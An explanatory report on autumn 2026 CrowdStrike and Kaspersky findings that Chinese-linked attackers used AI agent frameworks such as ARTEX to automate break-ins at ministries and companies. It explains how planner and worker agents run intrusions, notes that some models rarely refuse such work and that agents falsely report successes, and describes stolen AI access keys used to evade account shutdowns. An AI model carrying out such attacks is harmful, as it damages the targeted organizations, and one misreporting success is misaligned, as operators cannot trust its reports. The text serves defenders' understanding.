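# AI-agent cyberattacks by Chinese-linked hackers: the CrowdStrike and Kaspersky reports of autumn 2026

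## The two reports and the terms they use

In autumn 2026, two computer security companies each described a series of break-ins in which an AI system chose many of the commands that a human hacker would once have typed. *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026), published by the American company CrowdStrike on October 29, describes espionage against more than 200 organizations by a group using an AI tool named ARTEX. CrowdStrike links the group to China and calls it Vapor Panda. On November 2, the Russian company Kaspersky described a smaller case, in which Chinese-speaking attackers used a different tool, CyberStrikeAI, against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America.

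Kaspersky calls its work the first detailed technical analysis of a real AI-automated attack on organizations, in an announcement that ran in the Russian trade press as CNews' *«Лаборатория Касперского» представила первый подробный технический анализ реальной атаки на организации* (2026). CrowdStrike's report of October 21 had already described four groups that ran attacks through AI agents, so whether Kaspersky's analysis was first depends on what counts as detailed. Geller (2026) covered the CrowdStrike report for the news site Cybersecurity Dive in *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions*.

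On November 3, Zorz (2026) discussed the two cases together for Help Net Security in *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks*. Zorz writes that the campaigns do not appear to be connected. The tools and the kinds of victim differ, and Kaspersky did not tie its case to any known group, but nobody has ruled out a link between the people involved. In both cases, a person picks the targets and sets the goals, and a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, decides which commands to run.

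### The stages of an intrusion

Breaking into an organization's network takes many steps, most of them tedious, which security specialists sort into stages. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert issued on November 13, uses the customary names: initial reconnaissance, initial access, foothold, privilege escalation, internal reconnaissance, lateral movement, and so on through data theft. The stages are listed in order for convenience, but intruders return to earlier ones and often work on several at once.

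An intruder starts from outside the organization, trying to learn which of its machines can be reached from the internet, what software they run and who has accounts on them. The intruder then needs one weak point to get in, such as a program that lacks its latest security fix or a password that someone has also used elsewhere. Attackers also try a few common passwords on many accounts, which is called password spraying. For most of the history of hacking, a person started each attempt, read the error message that came back and decided what to try next.

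Once inside, the intruder usually leaves a backdoor, a hidden way to get back into the system later. The next step is to explore. The intruder often doesn't know what the machine is for, and has to find out what the current account is allowed to do and which other machines are within reach. A person did this by typing a query, reading a page or two of output and keeping notes.

The first account an intruder captures is usually an ordinary one, so the next task is to gain privileges. In a Windows network, the main goal is a domain administrator account, which controls every machine and user in the organization. A human intruder might spend days searching files and settings for a password an administrator left behind. Each new password opens more machines, and moving from the first compromised machine to others in the same network is called lateral movement. Finally, the intruder decides which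 data is worth taking and copies it out. Security companies call everything an intruder does after getting in "post-exploitation activity". The term matters for reading their figures, because "targeted" covers both organizations that attackers only probed and those where they read the mail.

*China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (Kapko, 2026) reports a comparison from Adam Meyers, who runs CrowdStrike's work on tracking attackers. In 15 years of observing human attackers, the company typically saw up to 40 commands an hour. With ARTEX, the rate could exceed 1,500. The comparison probably overstates the gain, because commands that fail still count toward the rate. Still, if nine in ten of the agents' commands were wasted, 150 useful ones an hour would remain, nearly four times the human rate.

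The stages have not changed. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), a bulletin from the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, states that the new tools do not change attackers' techniques or the weaknesses they target. The tools increase the speed of attacks, the number of organizations attacked and the variety of routes attackers try. Meyers told Kapko much the same.

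### Agents, frameworks, controllers and implants

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an AI agent when someone runs it in a loop where the model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next action.

Suppose a company wants to know which of its servers lack security updates. An administrator types that request in plain English. The software around the model passes it on, along with a description of the available tools: one reads the company's inventory of machines, another checks what software a server runs, and a third looks up the newest version of a program. The model outputs text that amounts to "read the inventory", and the software does so and adds the list to the record. The list contains forty servers. The model requests the software version on the first and continues down the list until server 23 does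 not respond. A conventional script, which follows steps that a programmer wrote beforehand, would stop there or skip the machine unless the programmer had foreseen the problem. The model can try another way, perhaps by checking last month's maintenance log for the version that server 23 had then. When it has gone through the list, it writes a report: 31 servers are up to date, eight are not, and one needs to be checked in person.

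The agent looked in the maintenance log without being told to, using only a goal, some tools and the result of its last attempt. An agent that attacks a network has the same things, with different tools. Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026) describes CyberStrikeAI as a tool that breaks a broad objective into a series of actions, checks what each one returns, and revises and retries the ones that fail without waiting for a person.

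Providers measure and price the use of language models in tokens, units of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. In the simplest arrangement, the software resends the whole record to the model at every turn of the loop, so a long job uses far more input tokens than output tokens. According to Geller, two of the four groups in CrowdStrike's October 21 report used quite simple software around their models and still broke into numerous organizations. CrowdStrike concluded that the main obstacle to running such attacks on a large scale is the token budget, more than the engineering.

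An agent framework is the software around the model. It gives the model tools and memory, and often divides the work among several agents, with one planning and others carrying out the plan. Geller calls it an AI "harness", while CISA uses the term "agentic offensive frameworks" for a class that includes ARTEX, CyberStrikeAI and three others. A framework need not contain any AI of its own. According to the FBI's alert, ARTEX has no model inside it and connects to outside ones, including Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and the Chinese DeepSeek. A sentence such as "ARTEX broke into the server" therefore does not distinguish between at least three things: the framework, whichever model it was using, and the operator, the person who picks the targets, sets the goals and directs the agents.

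The controller is the attacker's server from which the framework runs. Security companies more often call it a "command-and-control server", or C2. An implant is a program left on a victim's machine that carries out orders sent from outside. A backdoor may be an implant, but it may also be something as simple as an extra user account. In the case that Kaspersky investigated, Zorz explains, the planning took place on the controller, and the implant contained no AI and executed the commands it received. The instructions and the agents' own notes are on the controller, so an investigator who has only the victim's machine finds an unremarkable program and a list of commands, and has to infer from their speed and pattern that a model wrote them.

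### Why anyone can download such tools

Decipher reports that ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI were both designed for authorized penetration testing. A penetration test is an attack on a system, made with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses before someone else does. Banks, hospitals and government offices pay for such tests. The testers need software that can actually break in, because otherwise the test would not show whether the defenses hold.

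Testers have long published much of this software for anyone to download and alter for free, and they have decent reasons. A small organization that cannot afford a consultant can test its own systems, students can learn the trade, and makers of defensive products can study what a tool does and learn to recognize it. Other programmers find mistakes and add features. Some also argue that serious criminals will write or buy their own tools anyway, so secrecy would mostly handicap defenders.

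That last argument is weaker for an agent framework than for older tools, which still needed a user who understood their output. The FBI's alert warns that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex attacks on several targets at once. Such people could not have written ARTEX themselves.

A security test is distinguished from a crime by the owner's permission, which the program cannot reliably check. According to the FBI, ARTEX's developer said that the tool was for authorized testing within defined limits. Greig's *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (2026) reports that after attackers began using it, the developer denied responsibility for their crimes and eventually removed the code from GitHub, a code-sharing site. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a news item on the bureau's warnings, cautions that some of the ARTEX installations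 visible on the internet belong to researchers and to red teams, testers who play the part of an attacker. Finding the tool on a server is therefore not by itself evidence of an attack.

### Where the evidence comes from

Security companies learn about attacks mainly through customers who pay them for monitoring. CrowdStrike sells a program called Falcon that runs on customers' machines and reports suspicious activity, and a company team named OverWatch searches for intruders. Kaspersky also collects data from its customers' machines, known as telemetry, and Kaspersky (2026) used it to survey threats in the Middle East, Turkey and Africa in the first half of the year. Such data shows fairly precisely what happened on a monitored machine, but it doesn't cover organizations that bought another product or none.

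Attackers sometimes carelessly leave their own systems exposed. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) reports that the ARTEX controller in the Vapor Panda case was intermittently exposed, along with its tools, its files on targets and transcripts of the agents at work. Such a find is very informative because it contains both the operator's instructions and their results. Language models sometimes produce false reports of success, however, so a claim in a transcript that an agent accessed a server is stronger evidence when it matches the server's own records.

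A further source is incident response, in which specialists come in after a break-in, collect logs and copies of disks, and reconstruct the events. Kaspersky sells this service together with continuous monitoring. It yields the fullest account of any one victim and says little about how many others there were. Victims also go to the police: the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a public notice of December 5, rests on reports made to the bureau and on its own investigations. ("Super intelligence" is the term that US agencies now use for AI in general.)

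The public sees only a selection of this material. Kaspersky's subscription service produces more than 200 reports a year, based on tracking over 900 attackers and campaigns, according to a company press release on the Chinese news portal 中华网, *掌握战略决策* (2026). A free report is partly an advertisement for the paid ones and for the sensors. That is no reason to doubt its facts, and a company that invented an intrusion would risk being exposed by a rival that had seen the same machines. But outsiders can rarely check them, because victims seldom want to be named. Bot Mutiny points out that neither CrowdStrike's report nor an article about it on the news site BleepingComputer cites confirmation from a government or a victim.

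### Why one group has several names

Investigators almost always begin with traces rather than a person, such as a server address that turns up in two break-ins or a program that few attackers have. When enough traces overlap, a company treats the intrusions as the work of one group and gives the group a name. The name stands for the evidence that company has, and each company has different evidence because it has different customers. One company's single group may be two groups at another, or half of a group at a third. Most companies keep their own lists of names, because using a rival's name would mean vouching for evidence they have not seen.

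Security companies also name groups in different styles. CrowdStrike uses an animal to show a group's country, such as Panda for China and Bear for Russia. Microsoft uses the word Storm and a number for activity it is still sorting out, such as Storm-0940, which it has also connected with ARTEX. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, prefers codes such as CL-CRI-1131, in which the letters mark a cluster of activity with a criminal motive. CrowdStrike says that Vapor Panda and Storm-0940 are separate sets of activity rather than two companies' names for one group, although both are linked to China and to the same tool in the same autumn.

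"China-nexus" is CrowdStrike's term for groups that it links to China, which is a weaker claim than saying that the Chinese government ordered a particular attack. Kaspersky often sorts attackers by language instead. *APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q4 2025* (2026), from Kaspersky's industrial systems team, ICS CERT, lists attacks by Sandworm under the heading "Russian-speaking activity", although the American and British governments have publicly identified Sandworm as a unit of Russian military intelligence. When Kaspersky calls the operators in its November case Chinese-speaking, it is describing the language they work in and leaving open where they live and who, if anyone, employs them.

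## How ARTEX works and how it spread

ARTEX had been public for barely three months when CrowdStrike reported on Vapor Panda. Its developer had withdrawn it by then, but that did little to stop people from using it.

### From release to withdrawal

A developer who writes in Chinese and goes by Autumn-27 published the code on GitHub on July 26, 2026. The date comes from Censys, a company that scans the internet for exposed machines, according to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026). Greig puts the release in August. The Wall Street Journal has identified Autumn-27 as Li Puhua, a Chinese security engineer.

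The developer's GitHub account also offers ScopeSentry, a program that scans for an organization's internet-facing machines and websites, and Norma, a code library that ARTEX uses. More than 2,000 GitHub users have starred, or bookmarked, ScopeSentry, so the developer probably had an audience before ARTEX appeared. Censys estimates that ARTEX collected 1,500 to 2,000 stars in its first ten weeks. ARTEX's design was not wholly new, since its documentation cited Cairn, another Chinese-developed attack framework, as a reference.

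In September, ARTEX won "Agent+", a red-team challenge held by the Chinese technology company Baidu. IntelFusions' *AI agent tied to China's Storm-0940 hits software vendors* (2026) reports this in its summary of research by the security company Wiz. Entrants in such contests normally attack targets that the organizers have provided or approved. The win was legitimate publicity for a testing tool, but it also showed criminals that the tool worked.

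According to the FBI, malicious use of ARTEX began no later than August, within about five weeks of its release. Public evidence came later, when investigators found traces of ARTEX in attacks on South Korean banks in late September and on Japanese companies in October.

On October 8, Autumn-27 posted a statement on GitHub, which *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’* (Cox, 2026) quotes in English. The developer had learned that attackers were misusing ARTEX, denied any association with them, and called such use "entirely counter to my original intent". According to YAC News, that intent covered learning and research as well as authorized testing. The developer ended by announcing that ARTEX would receive no more updates and would become closed source, with its code no longer shared.

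The explanation is plausible, since seven South Korean financial institutions had disclosed breaches in roughly the two weeks before. YAC News points out that "closed source" in the announcement suggests that Autumn-27 kept the code and might go on using it, while "no more updates" suggests that the work is over. GitHub shows the same "not found" page whether an owner has deleted a project or made it private, so an outsider cannot tell which the developer did.

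The announcement could not apply to copies that people already had. Autumn-27 had released ARTEX under the AGPL-3.0, an open-source license that lets anyone copy, change or sell a program as long as they pass on the source code under the same terms. The license is irrevocable for people who follow its conditions, though a developer can make later versions closed-source.

### Planners, workers and a shared graph

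The operator gives ARTEX a target and an objective in ordinary language. According to IntelFusions, a planner agent then picks the next step, and worker agents carry it out with existing testing tools that people have run by hand for years. Every result goes into a shared graph of assets and findings, which the planner checks before picking the next step. The language model is mostly used to choose what to try and interpret the results. Older software does the technical work, which is one reason the attacks look so familiar to investigators.

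"Graph" here means a network of points and links rather than a chart. A point might stand for a machine or an account, and a link might mean that the account can log in to the machine.

A harmless example shows why such a record is useful. Suppose a town museum has 600 old, unlabeled photographs and wants a date and a place for each. The planner assigns one worker to read any lettering in the pictures, another to search the local newspaper's archive, and a third to compare buildings with old street maps. The first worker finds a bakery's sign in photograph 212, so it adds the bakery to the graph and links it to the photograph. The planner can now assign a search for the bakery. The newspaper worker finds that it opened in 1931 and burned down in 1938, and adds both dates to the graph. Photograph 212 must have been taken between those dates, and so must photograph 87, which a different worker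 had linked to the same bakery an hour earlier without finding out anything more about it.

Each worker took a task, did it and wrote down the result where all the others could use it, so the workers never had to talk to one another or wait their turn. The museum could have fifty workers work on fifty photographs at once, with any discovery about one photograph available for the rest. A single agent would have to go through the photographs one at a time, which is slow, and its growing record would use more tokens at every step.

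The museum wants a narrower date for photograph 212, but the newspaper archive has no issues from 1934 to 1936. The worker records that the search failed and why. The planner checks what else the graph links to the photograph, finds a tram in the background, and sends a worker to the tram company's records. No worker tries the missing newspapers again, because the graph records failures as well as successes.

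Mistakes also spread through a shared record. If the first worker misreads the bakery's sign, every photograph linked to that bakery gets the wrong date, and the planner then assigns tasks based on the error. Similarly, one false report of success can convince an operator who trusts the graph that a break-in occurred when it did not.

Victims' logs are consistent with this description. The FBI's notice of December 5 lists typical signs of an AI-driven attack, including quickly revising failed requests and using newly discovered passwords. A planner with an up-to-date record would do both. In the attacks that Wiz studied in October, some sessions lasted 24 to 30 hours. Most of the attempts failed, as IntelFusions notes, but this kind of attacker can keep trying with little effort and needs to succeed only once.

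*Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026), a later report from Wiz, describes a campaign in which the agents labeled their own work with task numbers that kept rising from one victim to the next. The numbering, along with other clues, helped Wiz connect activity at more than a dozen organizations to one operator, with varying confidence. It also suggests that the operator was running many break-ins from a single list of tasks.

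### How many copies there are

A fork is a copy of a project, which any GitHub user can make with one click. IntelFusions reports that ARTEX had more than 12,000 forks when the developer withdrew it. That figure is hard to believe, because a month later McCarthy and Ramati, writing for the company whose research IntelFusions was summarizing, mention "hundreds of forks". ARTEX also had at most 2,000 stars, which are GitHub's bookmarks, and a project normally has fewer forks than stars because people tend to bookmark a project more readily than they copy it.

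An English translation of ARTEX appeared on GitHub the day the original disappeared. By November 24 it had nearly 18,500 stars and more than 6,900 forks, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). At the same ratio of forks to stars, the original would have had about 750 forks on October 8, so hundreds is the more likely number for the original. That number is much too low for all the versions together by late November, when the translation alone was gaining a fork about every two minutes on its busiest reported day.

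Most forks are probably idle duplicates. ReversingLabs, a company that checks software for tampering, examined 184 finished builds of ARTEX and sorted them into 11 families, all with the same core. Some carry other names. One is described by its maintainers as a continuation of Autumn-27's code that they keep up to date, so development has continued since official updates ended.

There is also a paid edition, ARTEX PRO. The FBI and Google both mention it, but YAC News notes that neither names the seller, and the published evidence does not establish who it is. The developer is a natural suspect, having just announced a move to closed source. However, the license lets anyone sell a version, and The Hacker News lists ARTEX-Pro among the renamed forks, which suggests that the seller is someone else.

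Someone hid a backdoor in at least one copy of ARTEX, according to YAC News's account of a November 6 research note from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The copy was a ready-to-run package on Docker Hub, a public store of packaged software, and the backdoor gave outsiders control of any computer running it. The package had about 9,000 downloads, and between November 2 and 4 the tampered version was running on 62 installations visible from the internet. The alliance found no public report of anyone using the backdoor. Anyone who did could have taken data that an attacker running this copy had stolen, or a client's data from a consultant using it for an authorized test.

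The number of ARTEX consoles, the web pages from which operators run the tool, is a better measure of use than forks and downloads, which measure interest. McCarthy and Ramati write that the console was open to the internet by default and that many operators never closed it. Companies that scan the internet can therefore count the consoles. On November 5, Lake (2026), writing for Censys in *ARTEX*, reported 1,465 machines with exposed installations. The FBI put the number at over 1,600 in its alert a week later.

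The largest count comes from the security company Intezer. Its researchers went through scanning data from June 1 to November 24 and found 8,427 exposed consoles, about 4,200 of them online in the final week, The Hacker News reports. These numbers are hard to compare with those from Censys because Intezer added up every address that appeared over several months. Half of the consoles stayed reachable for no more than eight days, and Intezer counted a console twice if it moved to a new server. Researchers and red teams run many of the consoles, so the total is not an estimate of the number of attackers. But scans can't find installations behind a firewall, where a careful spy would keep one.

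Of the 8,427 consoles, 7,596 first appeared after Autumn-27 withdrew the code. The withdrawal probably just failed to slow a spread that was already well under way. Fewer than ten new consoles a week were appearing in August, but 831 had appeared by the time of the withdrawal, so nearly all of those came in September and the first days of October, at an average of well over a hundred a week. The rate then rose to between 900 and 1,300 a week, in the same weeks in which the attacks became international news. The Hacker News concludes that the withdrawal had the opposite of its intended effect. The withdrawal may have drawn extra attention to the tool, but the news probably drew most of it.

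About 80 percent of the consoles with a readable title had a Chinese interface, 19 percent an English one and about 1 percent a Korean one. The interface language shows only which version people installed, since someone who speaks no Chinese can still install the Chinese version. The English translation has 18,500 stars, many times what the original had collected by October, but English versions account for fewer than one in five of these consoles.

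McCarthy and Ramati warn against treating "ARTEX activity" as a single campaign, because unrelated operators are behind it. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that have used the tool: Crystal Typhoon, Salt Typhoon, Onyx Sleet, Pearl Sleet, Storm-0940 and Storm-3358. Microsoft uses "Typhoon" for groups it links to China and "Sleet" for North Korean groups. According to Microsoft, the groups used ARTEX to speed up work they were already doing, such as exploring networks and attacking passwords. Most of them were already experienced intruders, though the FBI also worries about newcomers with little skill.

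### Why withdrawing one part does not stop the attacks

Autumn-27 could withdraw only the framework, because the operator supplies the model. Vehent (2026), in *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models*, calls ARTEX "an orchestration layer, not a model". CrowdStrike found that Vapor Panda connected it to two models, DeepSeek and another commercial one. An attack of this kind needs both a framework and a model, so removing either would stop it unless the operator had a replacement.

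ARTEX is not hard to replace. If GitHub had removed every copy on October 8 and nobody had kept one, DeepSeek's models would have been just as capable the next day, and an operator could have connected them to other software. McCarthy and Ramati have seen attackers use Cairn, CyberStrikeAI and HexStrike, as well as Hermes, a general-purpose framework not designed for hacking. Some attackers write their own frameworks. The simple software that Geller described in two of the October cases suggests that this doesn't take much skill.

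The company behind a model can also close the accounts of customers who use it for attacks. ARTEX will still work, because the operator can connect a different company's model. The replacement may be worse at the job, and switching may take a few days. But attackers do not seem to need the best models. The FBI found that DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common on the attackers' servers it has information about, because they are cheap and capable enough and rarely refuse such work.

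Vehent goes further and argues that closing accounts no longer works as a control once attackers run open-weight models on their own machines. The makers of an open-weight model publish the trained model itself, so anyone with suitable hardware can download it and run it without an account. Vehent is plainly right about attackers who do this, because a company cannot switch off a file on someone else's computer. But running a large model takes costly equipment, and paying by the token is easier, so a good many operators probably still depend on a company that could cut them off. That company may also have records of what they asked the model to do.

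Even then, the account may belong to someone else. Greig reports that an Amazon study found groups using ARTEX to steal the digital keys that give paying customers access to AI models. The groups used the keys to run more agents, which searched for more keys. Closing such an account cuts off the customer whose key was stolen, and the thieves move on to another account.

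## CrowdStrike's report: Vapor Panda's attacks on more than 200 organizations

Vapor Panda's attacks with ARTEX began on October 17, 2026, nine days after the developer withdrew the code, so the group must have already had a copy or taken one of the many still online. CrowdStrike published its report on October 29, about two days after the 11-day period it covers. Kapko wrote the next day that the campaign was still active, so the report gives only early counts.

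### Who Vapor Panda is

CrowdStrike first identified the group in February 2021 and used to call it VexatiousTemper, according to The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026). It overlaps with a group that the security company Trend Micro calls Earth Estries.

Before this campaign, the group mostly spied on governments, think tanks, energy companies, and mining and other extractive companies. CrowdStrike describes the group's mission as "access development", which roughly means getting into networks and staying there so that the access is available when somebody wants it. Such a group benefits from every organization it gets into, even one it has no immediate use for, so a tool that works on many organizations at once suits it well.

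CrowdStrike had never seen Vapor Panda use AI tooling before October. The group may have done so earlier without CrowdStrike noticing, because a command that reaches a victim's machine looks the same whether a person or a model chose it. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told Kapko that the company had not seen a state-backed group use agents on this scale before. In the campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, hackers it also linked to China targeted about 30 organizations and succeeded against only a few, according to the University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*.

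### How CrowdStrike saw so much

CrowdStrike's OverWatch team saw attacks coming from a single ARTEX controller. Bot Mutiny reports that the controller sometimes exposed its contents, and that CrowdStrike recovered transcripts of the agents' work from it.

The total probably comes mostly from the controller's files, which can include every organization the operator targeted through it. CrowdStrike's sensors cover only its own customers, and it is unlikely that 200 ministries, chip companies and telecom providers were all customers. CrowdStrike knows that a person was directing the agents because the transcripts also contain the operator's instructions in Chinese.

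The controller was open only some of the time, so CrowdStrike may have missed part of what the agents did. The group may also have other controllers that it did not leave open.

A single controller does not prove that there was a single operator, since several people could have taken turns using it. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) and several other accounts attribute the campaign to one operator, but CrowdStrike itself writes about what such tools allow "a small team" to do.

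### The targets

The targets were in at least 14 countries. CrowdStrike lists foreign ministries in Latin America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East among them. A foreign ministry's mail is valuable to spies because it contains what diplomats report home and what their government plans to say in the next negotiation.

In one European country that CrowdStrike does not name, the group targeted the foreign ministry, the presidency, the prime minister's office, and bodies responsible for defense, justice, finance and intelligence. Targeting so many offices of one government makes sense because they share documents, so hackers who can't get into the foreign ministry may still find a copy of its report in the finance ministry's mail. Cornelißen (2026) writes in *ARTEX: Spionage mit KI-Agenten auf DeepSeek*, published on the German site KIberblick, that Germany, Austria and Switzerland do not appear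 in CrowdStrike's report.

In the United States, the operator put 19 organizations into one "engagement", a penetration testers' term for a single job, usually for a single client. The 19 were in the pharmaceutical, semiconductor, defense, nuclear and financial sectors. Vapor Panda also targeted American think tanks, as well as telecom providers in the United States, Belgium and the Philippines. Telecom providers are useful to spies because their records show who called whom.

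Meyers told Kapko that the group tends to focus on industries and places that Beijing considers economically or politically important. The list fits that description, but so would almost any list of ministries and chip companies.

Vapor Panda has been interested in governments and think tanks since 2021, but CrowdStrike had not named drug companies, chipmakers, banks or telecom providers among the group's main targets. Zorz writes that the group's target list grew along with its use of AI. The agents are a plausible reason, since they reduce the work needed to attack each additional target. But some of the apparent growth could come from CrowdStrike seeing more of the list. Before October, it presumably knew the group mainly from the break-ins it detected, and then it saw the attackers' own files.

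### How many organizations the attackers got into

News reports give several numbers for the campaign's results, ranging from nine to 140. They measure different things.

| What CrowdStrike reported | Organizations |
|---|---|
| Vapor Panda used ARTEX against them | more than 200 |
| Confirmed compromise, or moderate confidence of a successful intrusion | about 70 percent of the targets, or roughly 140 |
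| Confirmed post-exploitation activity | 9 |
| Password spraying or credential scanning | at least 12 more |

The evidence is strongest for the nine organizations where CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers got into the network and kept working there, for example by scanning it and trying passwords on more accounts. At the 12 others, which include American think tanks and European government bodies, CrowdStrike saw the attackers trying common passwords or looking for usable login details. Such attempts may fail completely, so the two figures do not add up to 21 confirmed break-ins.

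CrowdStrike reports extensive intrusions at the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries, a likely compromise of a third, and the compromise of an interior ministry in the Middle East. The two extensive intrusions are presumably among the nine confirmed cases, but the likely compromise may not be.

The 70 percent figure is separate from those counts. CrowdStrike gave it to Kapko, whose article says that about 70 percent of the targets either "were confirmed compromised" or showed evidence giving moderate confidence of a successful intrusion. The article's headline and first sentence say the group had compromised 140 organizations, which is 70 percent of 200, and the qualification appears only further down. By December, Trent was citing the 70 percent, with its qualification, next to the nine confirmed cases, without explaining how the two figures relate.

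Both figures can be right because the 70 percent rests on a lower standard of proof. If it includes the nine, CrowdStrike has some evidence that the attackers got into about 130 other organizations but has not confirmed any activity there afterward. Intelligence analysts generally use "moderate confidence" for a plausible conclusion that has decent evidence but needs more support.

CrowdStrike has not explained in detail what evidence it counted. It may have counted web shells, small programs that attackers leave on a web server to run commands. Meyers said that it takes the attackers very little to go through 200 targets and leave a web shell on each. A web shell is a successful intrusion even if the attacker never comes back to use it, so it would count toward the 70 percent without adding to the nine.

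Some of the evidence may also come from the agents' own transcripts, in which case the figure could be too high. In the 2025 campaign, the model often reported successes that had not happened, according to the University of Melbourne article. CrowdStrike knows about this problem and may have checked the transcripts against other evidence, but it had little time to do that for 200 organizations, especially those that were not its customers.

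The total number of break-ins is almost certainly higher than nine, and probably much higher. CrowdStrike can confirm activity most easily where its own sensor is running, and at one company the operator directed the agents toward machines without it. But the published evidence doesn't show that the total is anywhere near 140.

### The pharmaceutical company

CrowdStrike describes several intrusions in some detail. One was at a global pharmaceutical company, where an application failed to check a login statement properly.

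Many large companies let employees log in once a day. Suppose Maria, who works in accounting, enters her password in the morning. When she opens the travel expenses website an hour later, the company's login service sends the site a statement, called an assertion, that the user is Maria from accounting, so she doesn't have to enter her password again. The login service adds a digital signature that nobody else can produce, and the website should check this signature before letting her in.

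At the pharmaceutical company, an application accepted statements of a user's identity even when they had no signature. Anyone who could reach the application could write such a statement and log in as someone else.

A missing check like this can easily last for years. Maria's statements always carry a valid signature, so the website works for her whether or not it checks the signature, and nobody complains. The company finds out only if somebody deliberately tries a false statement, as a penetration tester would and as the agent did.

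The attackers needed more than the forged login to take over the whole company. The agent also exploited a flaw in how a program read documents, and a cloud account that could send commands to thousands of the company's machines. It ended up with an enterprise administrator account, which has wider powers than a domain administrator's because it covers all of an organization's Windows domains. Zorz calls the techniques familiar. Giving the cloud account so much power was also negligent, because very few tasks require control over thousands of machines at once.

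The group also attacked a second pharmaceutical company, according to Cornelißen. The weakness there was a service for managing the company's software, which accepted commands without a login from anyone who could connect to it. This weakness also goes unnoticed in daily use, since nothing shows employees that strangers could use the service too.

A human could have found any of these weaknesses, but the agents searched widely and persistently. They tried the companies' websites, cloud accounts, mail and remote access in parallel, and switched to another when one didn't work. Large companies have thousands of systems, and have always relied to some extent on the fact that a human intruder would probably not have time to look at most of them.

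### The Greek government body

In the Greek intrusion, the operator gave the agent a file exported from a government body's mail server in 2022. The file listed the server's users and contained authentication keys, which the government body had probably not changed since. With those keys, the agent could forge an administrator's login and read people's mail.

Such keys are more dangerous to lose than passwords. After someone logs in to a mail server, the server usually issues a pass so that the person does not have to retype the password for every message. The server uses a secret key to make these passes and to recognize them later. Someone who has stolen the key can make a pass for any user, including the administrator, without knowing anybody's password. The stolen key still works after all employees change their passwords, so the organization has to replace the key itself, which is called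 rotating it.

CrowdStrike wrote that the keys had "likely not been rotated" since 2022. The word "likely" seems cautious, because a forged pass would not have worked if the organization had replaced them. Organizations often put off replacing keys because changing one can log everybody out and break other programs that depend on it, while leaving it alone causes no visible trouble.

The attackers then found settings for the body's remote-access system in a user's sent mail. These settings, together with another key, gave them a way into the internal network. According to the operator, that key came from a leak of emails in May 2024.

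Somebody other than the agent had obtained the 2022 file earlier, and the operator chose to use it in October 2026. It isn't clear how long the group had had the file or why nobody had used it sooner. Perhaps it was among stolen data that no one had time to go through. If so, the case supports CrowdStrike's view that agents let a small team pursue more targets, because an old file becomes worth trying when doing so takes almost no effort. But the group may equally have bought or found the file the week before.

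CrowdStrike did not name the Greek body. On November 30, a month after its report, news broke in Greece of attacks on the Foreign Ministry and the Justice Ministry. ProtoThema's *Greek Foreign Ministry cyberattack linked to known Chinese hacker group* (2026) reports that Michalis Bletsas, head of Greece's National Cybersecurity Authority, linked the Foreign Ministry attack to a known Chinese group. The intruders accessed data on diplomats and other staff, according to Carassava's *China-Linked Hackers Breached Greece's Foreign Ministry, Cyber Chief Says* (2026). Government sources say the attackers reached only the ministry's unclassified communications system, according to IANS's *Chinese hacking group suspected in cyberattacks on Greek ministries* (2026). Although unclassified, that system carries official correspondence between Greek diplomats.

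The Greek newspaper Ethnos, in *Πώς έγινε η κυβερνοεπίθεση στο υπουργείο Εξωτερικών* (2026), identifies the Greek Foreign Ministry as the body described in CrowdStrike's report. Baros (2026), in *Grèce : des pirates liés à la Chine ont lu les e-mails*, also attributes the intrusion to Vapor Panda. He cites a report in the newspaper Kathimerini that the ministry had not noticed the intruders itself and that a third party told the Greek government they were reading the ministry's mail. Other Greek media say the third party was CrowdStrike, which had come across the exposed files.

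iGuRu.gr's *VAPOR PANDA και ARTEX* (2026) urges caution. This Greek technology site admits that it was tempted to connect the two stories, but found on a careful reading of CrowdStrike's report that they do not fit together so neatly. One obvious difficulty is that CrowdStrike describes an intrusion at one Greek body, while the Greek news concerns two ministries. The difficulty would disappear if Greece were also the unnamed European country on CrowdStrike's list, because the targets there included both a foreign ministry and a justice body. Cornelißen takes it to be a different country, and CrowdStrike has not said which one it is.

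The Foreign Ministry is probably the body that CrowdStrike described. The stolen mail matches, and so does the account of a private company finding exposed files. Bletsas's statement would then supply some of the government confirmation that Bot Mutiny looked for in early November and did not find. The statement may not be fully independent, however, because if the Greek government learned of the break-in from CrowdStrike, it may have learned the suspected culprit from CrowdStrike too.

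### The BLOODALCHEMY backdoor

Once inside, the attackers installed a backdoor called BLOODALCHEMY. Zorz and other writers report it at the nine organizations with confirmed post-exploitation activity, while Red Code's *Chinese hackers use ARTEX AI in automated attacks against 200 orgs* (2026) mentions it only at government organizations in Latin America and the Middle East. Red Code, a security company, was summarizing CrowdStrike's findings, so the broader account is probably closer to what CrowdStrike wrote.

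BLOODALCHEMY has been in use since at least 2023, according to Red Code, making it about three years older than ARTEX. The Hacker News describes it as a derivative of ShadowPad, an older backdoor that several China-linked groups have used.

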